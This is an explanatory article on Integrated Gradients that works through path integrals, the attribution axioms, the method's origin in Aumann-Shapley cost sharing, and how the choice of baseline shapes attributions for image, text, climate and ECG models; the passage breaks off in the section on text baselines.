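# Baselines and Paths in Integrated Gradients: Choosing the Reference Input, and Why the Straight Line Is the Default

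## How a path-based attribution is calculated

Feature attribution techniques explain a single output of a machine-learning model by assigning a number to each feature of the input. For example, if a bank's model scores a loan application, the numbers indicate how much of the score came from the applicant's income and how much from existing debts.

A path method starts from a reference input, called the baseline, and gradually changes it into the actual input. It credits each feature with the change in output that the feature's own movement causes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the best-known path method, Integrated Gradients (IG), which follows a straight line from the baseline to the input.

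The model F is a function that takes n numbers and returns one (for a classifier, the score of a single class). The input is x = (x₁, …, xₙ), the baseline is x', and the method divides the difference F(x) − F(x') among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues justify this comparison by the way people assign blame. When people call something a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it. The baseline represents the absence of the cause.

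### Why the slope at the input is not enough

If the model is linear, each feature's attribution is its coefficient multiplied by the amount the feature changed from the baseline. These attributions add up exactly to the change in the model's output. For a curved function, the natural substitute for the coefficients is the gradient, the list of partial derivatives ∂F/∂xᵢ. Each partial derivative is the slope of the output with respect to one feature while the others are held fixed. Early attribution methods for neural networks did roughly this, multiplying the gradient at the input by the feature values.

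Sundararajan and colleagues show how using the gradient at the input alone fails with a function of one variable, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, returns its argument when that is positive and zero otherwise, so f(x) equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. The function has only one feature, so that feature must be responsible for the whole increase. But the slope at x = 2 is 0, so an attribution based on the gradient there is also 0.

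This flattening, called saturation, is common in real networks. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) ran the image classifier Inception V4 on a series of images interpolated between a baseline and a photograph. The score for the correct class rose early in the series and then hardly changed, so the gradient at the photograph came from the part of the series where the score was nearly flat.

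Using the slopes at the endpoint can also make the total attribution too large. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) gives the example of a firm that buys a quantity a of a good at a foreign price p and an exchange rate c, and so spends a · p · c. Between two quarters, the quantity goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5. Spending rises from 4 to 90, a change of 86. Multiplying each change by the slope at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30, or 130.5 in all. Using the slopes at the initial values gives 1, 44 and 2, or 47 in all, which is too little. Sun and Sundararajan add that no systematic choice of a single point would work in general.

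### Adding up slopes along a path

A path-based attribution uses the slopes at all the points along a path from the baseline to the input. It divides the path into many small steps. In each step, feature i changes slightly, which changes the output by roughly the current slope with respect to feature i times the size of that change. Feature i's attribution is the sum of these amounts over all the steps, and the same calculation gives the attribution for every other feature. As the steps shrink, each sum becomes an integral.

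To write it down, let γ(t) be the point reached at time t, with γ(0) = x' and γ(1) = x. The attribution to feature i is

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · dγᵢ/dt dt

where ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) is the slope of the output in feature i at the point reached so far and dγᵢ/dt is the speed at which feature i is moving at that moment. This is the general path integral, and each choice of γ gives a different path method.

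IG takes the straight line γ(t) = x' + t(x − x'). Every feature then moves at a constant speed, xᵢ − x'ᵢ, which comes out in front of the integral:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x' + t(x − x')) dt

A feature's attribution is its change from baseline to input multiplied by the average slope along the path. In the ReLU example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is ½. The feature changes by 2, so its attribution is 1, which is the entire difference in output between the baseline and the input.

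That the attributions always sum to the gap takes only a few lines to prove, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set the argument out. Let g(t) = F(γ(t)) be the output as the path advances. By the chain rule, the rate at which g changes is the sum, over all features, of slope times speed. Hence

Σᵢ Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ Σᵢ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · dγᵢ/dt dt = ∫₀¹ dg/dt dt = g(1) − g(0) = F(x) − F(x').

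Nothing here depends on the path being straight. The total is a matter of the two endpoints, whereas the individual shares depend on the route, and sometimes by a lot. The purchasing example makes this visible:

| Rule | Quantity | Price | Exchange rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes at the final values | 18 | 82.5 | 30 | 130.5 |
| Slopes at the initial values | 1 | 44 | 2 | 47 |
| Straight line (IG) | 8.6 | 62.3 | 15.1 | 86 |
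| Quantity moves first, then price, then rate | 1 | 55 | 30 | 86 |
| Rate moves first, then price, then quantity | 18 | 66 | 2 | 86 |

Sun and Sundararajan suppose that the manufacturing department is responsible for the quantity and that management uses the attributions to set bonuses. The department's share of the blame is then 1, 8.6 or 18, depending on the path, although the attributions sum to 86 on all three paths.

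The slopes must also exist along the path. Networks built from ReLUs have corners where they do not. A path that only crosses a corner causes no problem, because a single point adds nothing to an integral, but IG can be undefined when the path runs along one. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). IG is undefined here because the function has a corner wherever x₁ = x₂, which includes every point on the straight line.

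### The basic properties

When an attribution looks wrong, the problem may be in the model or in the attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could not think of an empirical test that distinguishes the two, so they started from properties, called axioms, that any reasonable method should have.

The property just proved is called *completeness*: the attributions sum to the gap between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. If a model sets one customer's insurance premium 300 euros above the baseline customer's, the attributions to that customer's features add up to 300 euros.

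*Sensitivity* requires that if an input and a baseline differ in exactly one feature and have different outputs, that feature receives a non-zero attribution. The gradient violates this requirement in the ReLU example. IG satisfies it because any feature that did not change has a factor of zero in front of its integral, and completeness then assigns the entire difference in output to the feature that did. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that this reasoning needs a monotone path, one where no feature reverses direction. For example, let F = x₁ · x₂, with baseline (0, 1) and input (1, 1), so that only x₁ differs. Suppose the path lowers x₂ to 0, raises x₁ to 1, and then raises x₂ back to 1. The output changes only during the last step, so x₂ receives all the attribution even though it ends where it began.

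*Dummy* requires that a feature on which the function does not depend receive zero attribution. If a credit model never uses the applicant's postcode, its slope with respect to postcode is zero everywhere, so the integral of that slope along the path is also zero. Not every attribution method meets this requirement. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) examines one that averages the model's output over training examples sharing feature values with the input. When applied to a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten variables, the method still gave those seven non-zero attributions. An auditor checking that a model makes no use of a protected characteristic could wrongly conclude from such attributions that it does.

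*Linearity* means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. For example, if a hospital averages two risk models, and age has an attribution of 0.2 in one and 0.4 in the other, its attribution in the combined model should be 0.3. Path methods satisfy linearity because differentiation is linear, provided they use the same path for all the models.

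*Implementation invariance* requires identical attributions for two models that return the same output on every input, even if they compute it differently. For example, a program can compute the product of three variables as (x₁x₂)x₃ or as x₁(x₂x₃). Sundararajan and Najmi show that when all three variables are 0 in the baseline and 1 in the input, a method that divides credit layer by layer gives them ¼, ¼ and ½ with the first bracketing and ½, ¼ and ¼ with the second. IG gives each variable ⅓ in both cases because it uses only the function's slopes. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two earlier methods that pass contributions backwards through a network, also violate implementation invariance.

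A path method has all five properties if its path is monotone and does not depend on the model, so these properties are not enough to choose among such paths. The original argument for the straight line adds the requirement that interchangeable features receive equal credit.

### Computing the integral

For a deep network nobody can work out the integral exactly. Software replaces it with a sum over m evenly spaced points on the line:

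IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x' + (k/m)(x − x')), for k = 1, …, m

Each point on the path requires one gradient computation, which every deep-learning library supports. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the approximation within 5%. They advise developers to compare the sum of the attributions with the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline, and to increase the number of steps, m, if the two do not roughly agree. Their highly nonlinear translation model needed 100 to 1,000 steps. Sarpong and Commey still give 20 to 300 as the typical range.

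In the ReLU example, using more steps makes the attribution more accurate. With m = 1, the only point is the input itself, so the attribution is 0, the same failure as before. If the slope at the corner is counted as zero, the attribution is 0.9 with 20 steps and 0.98 with 100. The low end of the recommended range therefore misses the 5% mark even for this simple function.

Deciding whether a discrepancy is too large is partly a matter of judgement. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, who used 500 points, suggest comparing it with the size of the output. The check tests only the total, so errors in two features can cancel and go unnoticed. Any baseline will also pass once m is large enough.

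### The origin in cost sharing

The formula predates deep learning. In 1974 the game theorists Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published *Values of Non-Atomic Games*, a theory of how to divide what a group produces when it has so many members that each is negligible. According to *The Aumann-Shapley prices* (1988), a survey of the subject, Billera, Heath and Raanan were the first to apply the theory to cost sharing, in *Internal Telephone Billing Rates* (1978). They wanted rates for an organisation that buys telephone service in bulk and has to recover the whole cost from many small users. Cornell University adopted the scheme for its internal telephone billing.

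In a cost-sharing problem, xᵢ is one agent's demand, F(x) is the cost of meeting everyone's demands, and the attribution to xᵢ is that agent's share of the cost. The Aumann-Shapley rule treats production as growing from zero to the final quantities in fixed proportions, and charges each increment at its marginal cost at that point. IG is the same rule with features in place of agents, the model's output in place of cost, and the baseline corresponding to zero demand.

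The economists also knew that prices based only on the slope at the endpoint may not add up to the total cost. In *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*, Samet and Tauman (1982) proved that every pricing rule satisfying four conditions averages marginal costs along the line from zero to the final quantities, under some weighting. The conditions include that prices do not depend on units of measurement and that they add up when costs do. Putting all the weight on the final point gives ordinary marginal-cost pricing, the counterpart of the gradient at the input. Requiring revenue to equal cost, which is the equivalent of completeness, rules out this endpoint weighting and forces the weights to be uniform, leaving only the Aumann-Shapley price.

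Cost sharing does not carry over exactly to machine learning. Costs never fall when demand rises, but a model's output can rise or fall as a feature increases, so a negative attribution can make sense where a negative share of a bill would not. Attribution also compares two arbitrary points, whereas cost sharing always starts from zero. Sun and Sundararajan reject the obvious fix of computing shares from zero to each point and subtracting, because the result would describe a path from the baseline to zero and then to the input, and would ignore how the function behaves between the baseline and the input.

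The starting point causes more difficulty. Zero demand clearly means that the agent ordered nothing, but a pixel value of zero means black, and an image may contain a black object. Text models represent each word as a vector of numbers, and the all-zero vector does not correspond to any valid text input. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge this but use the zero vector anyway, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. In medical data, zero can represent a dangerous condition. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee note that a blood sugar level of zero would be fatal.

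The user has to choose a baseline and a path, because neither is part of the model. The baseline is the point from which each feature's change is measured, and it fixes the size of the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline. The path determines how that difference is divided among the features.

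## How the baseline enters the result

The baseline x' appears twice in the IG formula:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x' + t(x − x')) dt

The factor xᵢ − x'ᵢ in front of the integral measures how far the feature is from its baseline value and in which direction. The baseline is also one end of the line that the integral follows, so it determines which region the line crosses and which slopes are averaged. The attributions must sum to F(x) − F(x'), so their total also depends on the baseline's output, which usually differs from one baseline to another.

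Suppose a model estimates the price of an 80-square-metre flat. If the baseline is a 50-square-metre flat, the floor area changes by 30 square metres, the gap in the model's output is the difference between the two estimated prices, and the slopes are measured at sizes between 50 and 80. If the baseline is all zeros, the floor area changes by 80 square metres, the gap is probably close to the whole estimated price, and many of the slopes are measured at sizes that no flat has.

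### Four baselines with the same output

A function of two variables is enough to separate these effects. Let F = x₁ · x₂ and let the input be (1, 1), where the output is 1. The four baselines (0, 0), (0.5, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) all have x₂ = 0, so the output at each baseline is 0 and the gap is 1.

With baseline (b, 0), the straight-line path has x₁ = b + t(1 − b) and x₂ = t at time t.

- x₁ changes by 1 − b. The slope of the product with respect to x₁ is the current value of x₂, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 and averages ½. The attribution to x₁ is therefore (1 − b)/2.
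- x₂ changes by 1. The slope with respect to x₂ is the current value of x₁, which moves steadily from b to 1 and averages (1 + b)/2. The attribution to x₂ is therefore (1 + b)/2.

The two always add up to 1, but the division depends on b:

| Baseline | Change in x₁ | Average slope in x₁ | Attribution to x₁ | Change in x₂ | Average slope in x₂ | Attribution to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
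| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The average slope with respect to x₁ is the same in every row, so the attribution to x₁ varies only because of the factor in front of the integral. x₂ always goes from 0 to 1, yet its attribution triples between the first row and the last, only because the line passes through different values of x₁ in each row.

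A baseline of (0.5, 0.5) shows the effect of the gap. The output there is 0.25, which leaves 0.75 to divide, so each feature receives 0.375. The split is still even, as with (0, 0), but the amounts are smaller.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the baseline has a score near zero. The attributions then divide up the output itself, so the user can interpret them without mentioning the baseline. All four baselines in the table score exactly zero, but each divides the output differently.

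### The linear case

In a linear model the slopes are the same everywhere, so the attribution to feature i doesn't depend on which region the line crosses. It is wᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight. For F = 2x₁ + 3x₂, with the same input and the same four baselines, the attribution to x₁ is 2, 1, 0 and −2, while the attribution to x₂ is 3 every time. Changing one feature's baseline value changes that feature's attribution and the total, but not the other feature's attribution.

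The user has to choose a baseline even for a linear model. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, point out that the obvious explanation of a linear prediction, that each feature contributes wᵢxᵢ, is correct only if the baseline is zero. They conclude that the attribution task itself requires a baseline, however simple the model is.

In a deep network, the factor, the gap and the region all vary together, and the effect on the result can be large. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tests IG with three baselines on 500 photographs, using the image classifier ResNet18. The attribution maps are scored with DiffID, where higher is better. Changing only the baseline nearly doubled IG's score, from 0.156 with an all-zero image to 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. An image of the average colour gave 0.272.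 The paper promotes a competing path, and a score of this kind does not establish which map is right.

### Features that have their baseline value

When a feature has the same value in the input and the baseline, the factor xᵢ − x'ᵢ is zero, so the attribution is zero whatever the slopes are. Using more integration steps does not change this. In the third row of the table, x₁ has an attribution of zero, although setting it to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

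With images, this means that IG gives zero attribution to any pixel that has the same colour as the baseline. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises a blackbird. With a black baseline, the bird's black pixels get zero attribution even if the model used them to identify the bird. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee show this with a photograph of a killer whale, which Inception V4 classified correctly and with high confidence. The attribution map did not highlight the black parts of the whale. If the baseline is another uniform colour, pixels of that colour get zero attribution instead.

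The same happens in their example of a patient whose blood sugar is zero. With an all-zero baseline, blood sugar receives no attribution, even if that zero is why the model rates the patient as high-risk.

The baseline is supposed to represent missing features, so integrated gradients is working as intended when it gives zero attribution to a feature at its baseline value. This becomes a problem when the model also treats that value as evidence, as with black pixels in a picture of a blackbird when the baseline is a black image. A zero attribution can then mean either that the model ignores the feature or that the feature has its baseline value, and readers can't tell which from the attribution alone.

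Features close to their baseline values can also receive little importance, even where the slope is steep, because IG multiplies the average slope by the feature's difference from its baseline. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that meteorologists use as a standard example of chaos. The system's state circles within one of two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. Between the lobes, where the variables x and y are both near zero, a tiny disturbance can determine which lobe comes next, and the slopes of the forecast were steepest there. But IG, with the average state as its baseline, gave all three variables little importance in this area. The average values of x and y are also close to zero, so these two variables differed little from their baseline values.

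Because the equations are known, Higgs and colleagues could calculate the system's exact slopes without the network and put them into each method's formula. The results grouped in the same way, with the plain slopes resembling the network's plain slopes and the slopes integrated from a baseline resembling the network's IG results. The contrast therefore comes from what the formulas measure and would remain with a perfect model. The slope describes what a small change to the current state would do, while IG describes how the current state's departure from the average contributed to the forecast.

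### Which side the baseline is on

The attribution of x₁ is +0.5 in the first row of the table and −0.5 in the last. The model, the input and the average slope are the same in both rows, but in the last row x₁ falls from 2 to 1 instead of rising from 0 to 1. Since the slope is positive, this fall lowers the output. Whenever a feature's average slope is positive, its attribution is positive if the baseline value is below the input value and negative if it is above.

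Suppose a credit model's score always rises with income, and an applicant earns 40,000 euros a year. Income gets a positive attribution if the baseline applicant earns 30,000 euros, but a negative one if the baseline applicant earns 50,000. An applicant who sees the negative attribution and doesn't account for the baseline could wrongly conclude that earning more would lower the score.

A heatmap of absolute values hides the reversal in sign, because a pixel that changes from +0.5 to −0.5 looks the same in both maps. Plotting absolute values is common practice, and Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee do it too.

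### Shifting the input

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) presented the influence of the baseline as a sign that attribution methods were unreliable. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that values ran from −1 to 0. It had the same weights as the original, but the constants in its first layer were adjusted to cancel the shift exactly. If the original first layer computes w·x + b, and m is the amount added to the input, the new constant is b − w·m. Both networks therefore gave the same output for every digit and had identical slopes.

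Kindermans and colleagues argued that the attributions should be identical too, a requirement they called input invariance. IG met this requirement when the baseline was a black image, defined as the lowest pixel value in the data, but produced different attribution maps for the two networks when the baseline was a vector of zeros.

A vector of zeros is a black image in the first network but a white image in the second, where black is −1 and white is 0. Using zeros as the baseline for both networks therefore compares attributions from a black baseline with attributions from a white one. With the white baseline, the digit's white strokes match the baseline and receive zero attribution, while the black background differs from it and can receive attribution.

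Kindermans and colleagues then found shifts for which the black baseline also failed. They added a checkerboard pattern to every image, and later a hand-drawn cat, and again adjusted the network to cancel the addition. The outputs stayed the same, but the checkerboard and the cat appeared in the attribution maps. Their baseline was still a uniform image at the lowest pixel value, which no longer matched black because the shift varied from pixel to pixel, so the difference between input and baseline contained the pattern.

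Later work attributes the problem to shifting the input without shifting the baseline. Lundstrom and colleagues list a property that IG satisfies, called affine scale invariance. Rescaling or shifting a feature's units leaves the attributions unchanged, provided the input, the baseline and the model all change to the new units. Under a shift m, the factor becomes (xᵢ + mᵢ) − (x'ᵢ + mᵢ), which still equals xᵢ − x'ᵢ, and the adjusted network has the same slopes at the shifted points as the original had at the old ones. The amount mᵢ can differ from pixel to pixel, so this covers the checkerboard and the cat. Tan (2022) repeated the uniform test in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, shifting the zero baseline by the same amount as the images, and the attribution maps stayed the same.

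If a model's temperature input switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit, a baseline of 0 °C has to be changed to 32 °F to represent the same temperature. Leaving the number at 0 would move the baseline to about −18 °C.

So the test identifies a practical risk rather than a flaw in IG's formula. Developers routinely rescale data before training, which can change what zero represents. If they subtract each feature's average, as is common, an all-zero baseline is the average input. Higgs and colleagues make this point about methods that do not require the user to choose a baseline. One of them multiplies each feature's value by its slope, which implicitly compares the input with zero, so rescaling the data changes what the input is compared with.

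In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) use the term "shift-invariant" for a different problem, the alignment of signals in time. They explain the predictions of a network that recognises physical activities, such as walking, climbing stairs and running, from a person's heartbeat. They recorded 54 people, and the network identified the activity with 98.5% accuracy. An all-zero baseline makes little sense here because no living heart produces a flat signal. Cardiologists judge a recording by comparing it with one taken at rest, so Getnet and colleagues use a recording of the person sitting as the baseline.

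This creates a new problem, because two recordings rarely start at the same point in a heartbeat. If the sharp spike of one beat lines up with a quiet stretch of the baseline, the factor xᵢ − x'ᵢ is large there only because of the timing. Getnet and colleagues therefore shift the resting signal by up to one heartbeat, wrapping the end around to the beginning. They keep the shift that best matches the target, as measured by the largest absolute inner product (the sum of the products of the two signals at each moment).

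With this baseline, the P and T waves, the small bumps before and after the spike, received the highest attributions. The spike (the QRS complex) scored low for almost all activities. Getnet and colleagues find this plausible because exertion changes the P and T waves much more than the spike. But the low score may also come from the formula. Good alignment places one spike on top of the other, so the difference between them is small and the attribution tends to be small too, even if the network depends on the spike. The result is therefore better evidence of which departures from rest the network uses than of which parts of the heartbeat it needs. Getnet and colleagues report no numerical comparison with a zero baseline, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

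### An attribution answers a comparison

These effects look less like defects if an attribution explains why the model produced this output rather than the baseline's. Philosophers call such explanations contrastive. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example of someone who drinks water. "He was thirsty" explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he chose water over tea. "He hates tea" would explain that choice. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, the paper calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil.

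The philosopher Germund Hesslow's account of explanation comes closest to IG. According to *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), he holds that an explanation concerns an object, one of its properties and a reference class of cases to compare the object with. In IG, the object is the input, the property is the model's output, and the baseline replaces the reference class. Sundararajan and colleagues meant the baseline to represent the "absence of a cause", which is one of many possible comparisons.

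Mamalakis and colleagues applied this reading to a climate model. They trained a network to take a map of the world's surface temperatures for one simulated year and estimate the global average that natural and human influences would produce without random year-to-year variation. For a map of 2022, the network's estimate was 15.4 °C. They then explained this one estimate with four baselines:

| Baseline map | Output at the baseline | Gap | Regions with the largest attributions |
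|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | almost 0 °C | 15.4 °C | Most of the zone between 55°S and 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

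With the all-zero map as the baseline, the attributions explain why the Earth is warmer than freezing, which is mainly due to the heat of the tropics and subtropics. With the 1850–1880 map, they explain why 2022 was warmer than the nineteenth century. The Himalayas contribute a great deal to this second difference but little to the first. Most attributions were positive with the all-zero baseline, because 2022 is warmer than that baseline, and negative with the 2070–2100 baseline, because 2022 is cooler.

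A large change from the baseline did not guarantee a large attribution. The polar regions had warmed strongly since 1850–1880 but contributed almost nothing. Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that temperatures there vary so much by chance that the network learned not to rely on them. The 2025 map also contained a strong pattern from the El Niño-Southern Oscillation, a natural alternation between warm and cool phases in the tropical Pacific, but the attributions did not highlight it. In both cases the difference from the baseline was large, so the slopes must have been small.

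Mamalakis and colleagues also ran the attribution method Deep SHAP, and its results were almost identical to IG's whenever the two shared a baseline. They warn that anyone comparing methods should use the same baseline for all of them, because using different baselines means asking different questions, and the different results can look like a disagreement between the methods. Higgs and colleagues also see an advantage in having to choose a baseline explicitly, because it "states the question being asked".

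However, the question has to name the baseline, not only its output. "Why 15.4 °C rather than 14.1 °C?" is incomplete because many different maps could lead the network to estimate 14.1 °C. In the product example, "why 1 rather than 0?" has a different answer for each of the four baselines. For the change from (2, 0) to (1, 1), the straight line gives a single answer, in which the rise in x₂ added 1.5 and the fall in x₁ subtracted 0.5.

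## Choosing a single reference input

If the user already has a comparison in mind, such as the climate of 2022 against that of the nineteenth century, that comparison determines the baseline. Often, though, the user only wants to know why the model gave this output, and needs a baseline that represents nothing in particular. Researchers want such a baseline to produce a low or neutral output, carry no signal, resemble the training data, and fit the user's question, but few inputs meet all four criteria.

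### Where the requirements conflict

A neutral output can mean several different numbers. One is a score near zero, which Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for the baseline. In one of their examples, a network predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. For one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs contributed −3%. These percentages make sense only if the baseline's score is close to zero.

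For classifiers, Mamalakis and colleagues prefer a baseline that makes all classes equally likely. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, likewise place the baseline on the decision boundary, where the model has no preference between the classes. With 1,000 classes, equal probabilities are 0.001 each, so this hardly differs from a score near zero. With two classes it differs a lot. Suppose a model estimates the probability of a disease that affects 2% of patients, and gives one patient 0.3:

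| Meaning of "neutral" | Output at the baseline | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Score near zero | 0 | 0.3 |
| Both classes equally likely | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Rate among all patients | 0.02 | 0.28 |

The attributions explain why the patient is probably healthy if we use the second baseline, and why the patient's risk is fifteen times the average if we use the third. Models that predict a quantity, such as a temperature, have no classes from which to derive a neutral value. Higgs and colleagues give this as one reason explanations are harder to interpret in regression.

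Even an agreed neutral output does not settle the baseline, since many different inputs can produce it.

Removing all signal from a baseline also makes it less realistic. A real photograph always shows something, so an image that shows nothing is unlike any photograph in the training data. In the climate study by Mamalakis and colleagues, the all-zero map likewise appeared in neither the training data nor the test data. The 2025 map is realistic, but it contains that year's El Niño. Averaging the maps from 1850 to 1880 smooths out such fluctuations, but the result is not the map of any actual year.

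### Why a low score is not enough

Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a low score, though easy to check, does not guarantee a good baseline. For example, someone could make a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of something quite different from an elephant, such as a microscope, so that an image classifier's "elephant" score for it drops to zero. The result is an adversarial example, an input altered to produce a particular output. It would pass the check, but if it were used as the baseline, the attributions could reflect the microscope as well as the elephant.

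A small function shows how this happens. Let F = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ is the evidence for an elephant and x₂ is evidence against it, such as the outline of a microscope. The input is (1, 0), which has an elephant and no microscope, and its score is 1. Three baselines all score exactly zero:

| Baseline | What it contains | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Neither | 1 | 0 |
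| (0, 1) | A microscope | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | Both | 0 | 1 |

With the last baseline, integrated gradients attributes the whole score to the removal of a microscope that was never in the input, and none of it to the elephant.

Sundararajan and colleagues therefore add that the baseline should convey "a complete absence of signal", so that the attributions show only features of the input. This requirement is much harder to test than a low score. With 1,000 classes, most ordinary photographs score near zero for "elephant", but deciding that an image contains no signal takes human judgement about what it shows, and the network may respond to patterns that people don't notice.

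### Images

The usual baseline for images is black. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that black signifies the absence of objects and is also a valid input to the network. They accept that an image of pure noise also signifies absence, but suggest that black may give cleaner pictures of edges. Using white or any other uniform colour likewise assumes that the colour represents absence. With any of these baselines, integrated gradients assigns zero attribution to pixels that match the baseline colour.

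In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee look for alternatives without this blind spot. Their maximum-distance baseline sets each pixel to whichever end of the valid range is farther from its original value. On a scale from 0 to 1, a value of 0.3 becomes 1 and a value of 0.8 becomes 0. Every value then differs from its baseline by at least half the range. But the result is a harsh negative of the photograph that still contains a lot of information about it, so it no longer represents missing information.

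A blurred copy of the photograph comes closer to what people mean by missing detail. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. This barely changes a patch of clear sky, so the sky pixels are close to their baseline values and tend to receive little attribution. Edges and fine textures change much more, so the blurred baseline favours them even if the network relies on large areas of uniform colour.

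Noise avoids this preference. A uniform-noise baseline draws each pixel value at random from the valid range. A Gaussian baseline adds random noise to the photograph itself and cuts off any values outside the range. A little Gaussian noise leaves the photograph recognisable and the gap close to zero, while a very large amount makes the baseline resemble uniform noise. With either baseline, some pixels will land near their original values by chance and receive almost no attribution, which is one reason to average over many draws. *Rethink Baseline of Integrated Gradients from the Perspective of Shapley Value* (2023) argues that no single baseline is adequate across different settings.

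### Testing the image baselines

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that earlier articles, including the original IG paper, had compared several ways of representing missing features. Their study adds a test of many candidate baselines on the same network, Inception V4, with the same 1,000 correctly classified photographs.

For each baseline, they ranked the pixels by attribution, removed the highest-ranked ones and measured how far the score for the correct class fell. If removing the top 10% of pixels lowers the network's confidence in "goldfinch" from 95% to 60%, those pixels mattered. A faster fall counts in favour of the baseline. Because the network needs a value for every pixel, they replaced the removed pixels with average values in one version and blurred values in another.

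Uniform noise and randomly chosen training images, both averaged over many draws, did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that baselines score better when they represent missing pixels the same way the test does. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee ask whether uniform noise would do better if the test replaced pixels with uniform noise.

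Another version of the test removed a whole box around the attribution map's centre of mass, because much of a single missing pixel's value can be inferred from its neighbours. All the baselines performed about equally, and only slightly better than a map of random noise. Photographs usually have their subject in the middle, which is also roughly where a random map's centre of mass falls.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Removing pixels produces images unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the image is unusual rather than because important pixels are missing. Every method used 500 samples, although averages over random baselines need more samples to settle than a single fixed baseline does. According to the study, the amounts of blur and Gaussian noise were somewhat arbitrary, and it does not name a best baseline.

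Users also cannot choose a baseline by picking the map that looks most sensible. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee altered images of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner encoded the correct answer. A network trained on these images was over 99% accurate and relied heavily on the corner. An edge detector, which does not use the network, traced the digits and looked like the better explanation. The gradient-based attributions, which used training images as baselines, correctly highlighted the corner.

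Artificial tasks with known answers give firmer evidence. Morasso and colleagues cite one such benchmark, by Arras and colleagues, in which the mean image and the mean value of each colour channel worked better as baselines than zero, which gave poor and unreliable results. This ranking may not carry over from artificial tasks to photographs.

### Text

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each one as a vector. The most common baseline replaces these vectors with zeros. It keeps the number of tokens the same, so the attributions cannot measure the effect of the text's length.

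Sundararajan and colleagues used the zero vector as the baseline to explain a network that predicts what kind of answer a question requires. The attributions showed that the network used "how many" as a sign of a numerical answer, as expected, but also used the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In the baseline for their translation system, they set every vector to zero except those of the markers for the start and end of the sentence, which received no attribution because they were the same in the input and the baseline. They found that the zero vector works well, but gave no figures comparing it with other choices.

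Developers add padding tokens as filler to make the texts in a batch equally long. A baseline made of padding uses a vector from the model's vocabulary and seems to represent the absence of text. However, developers usually set the model to ignore positions marked as padding. If that setting stays on, the words at those positions have no effect either. If the user turns it off, the model has to process a vector that may never have been trained.

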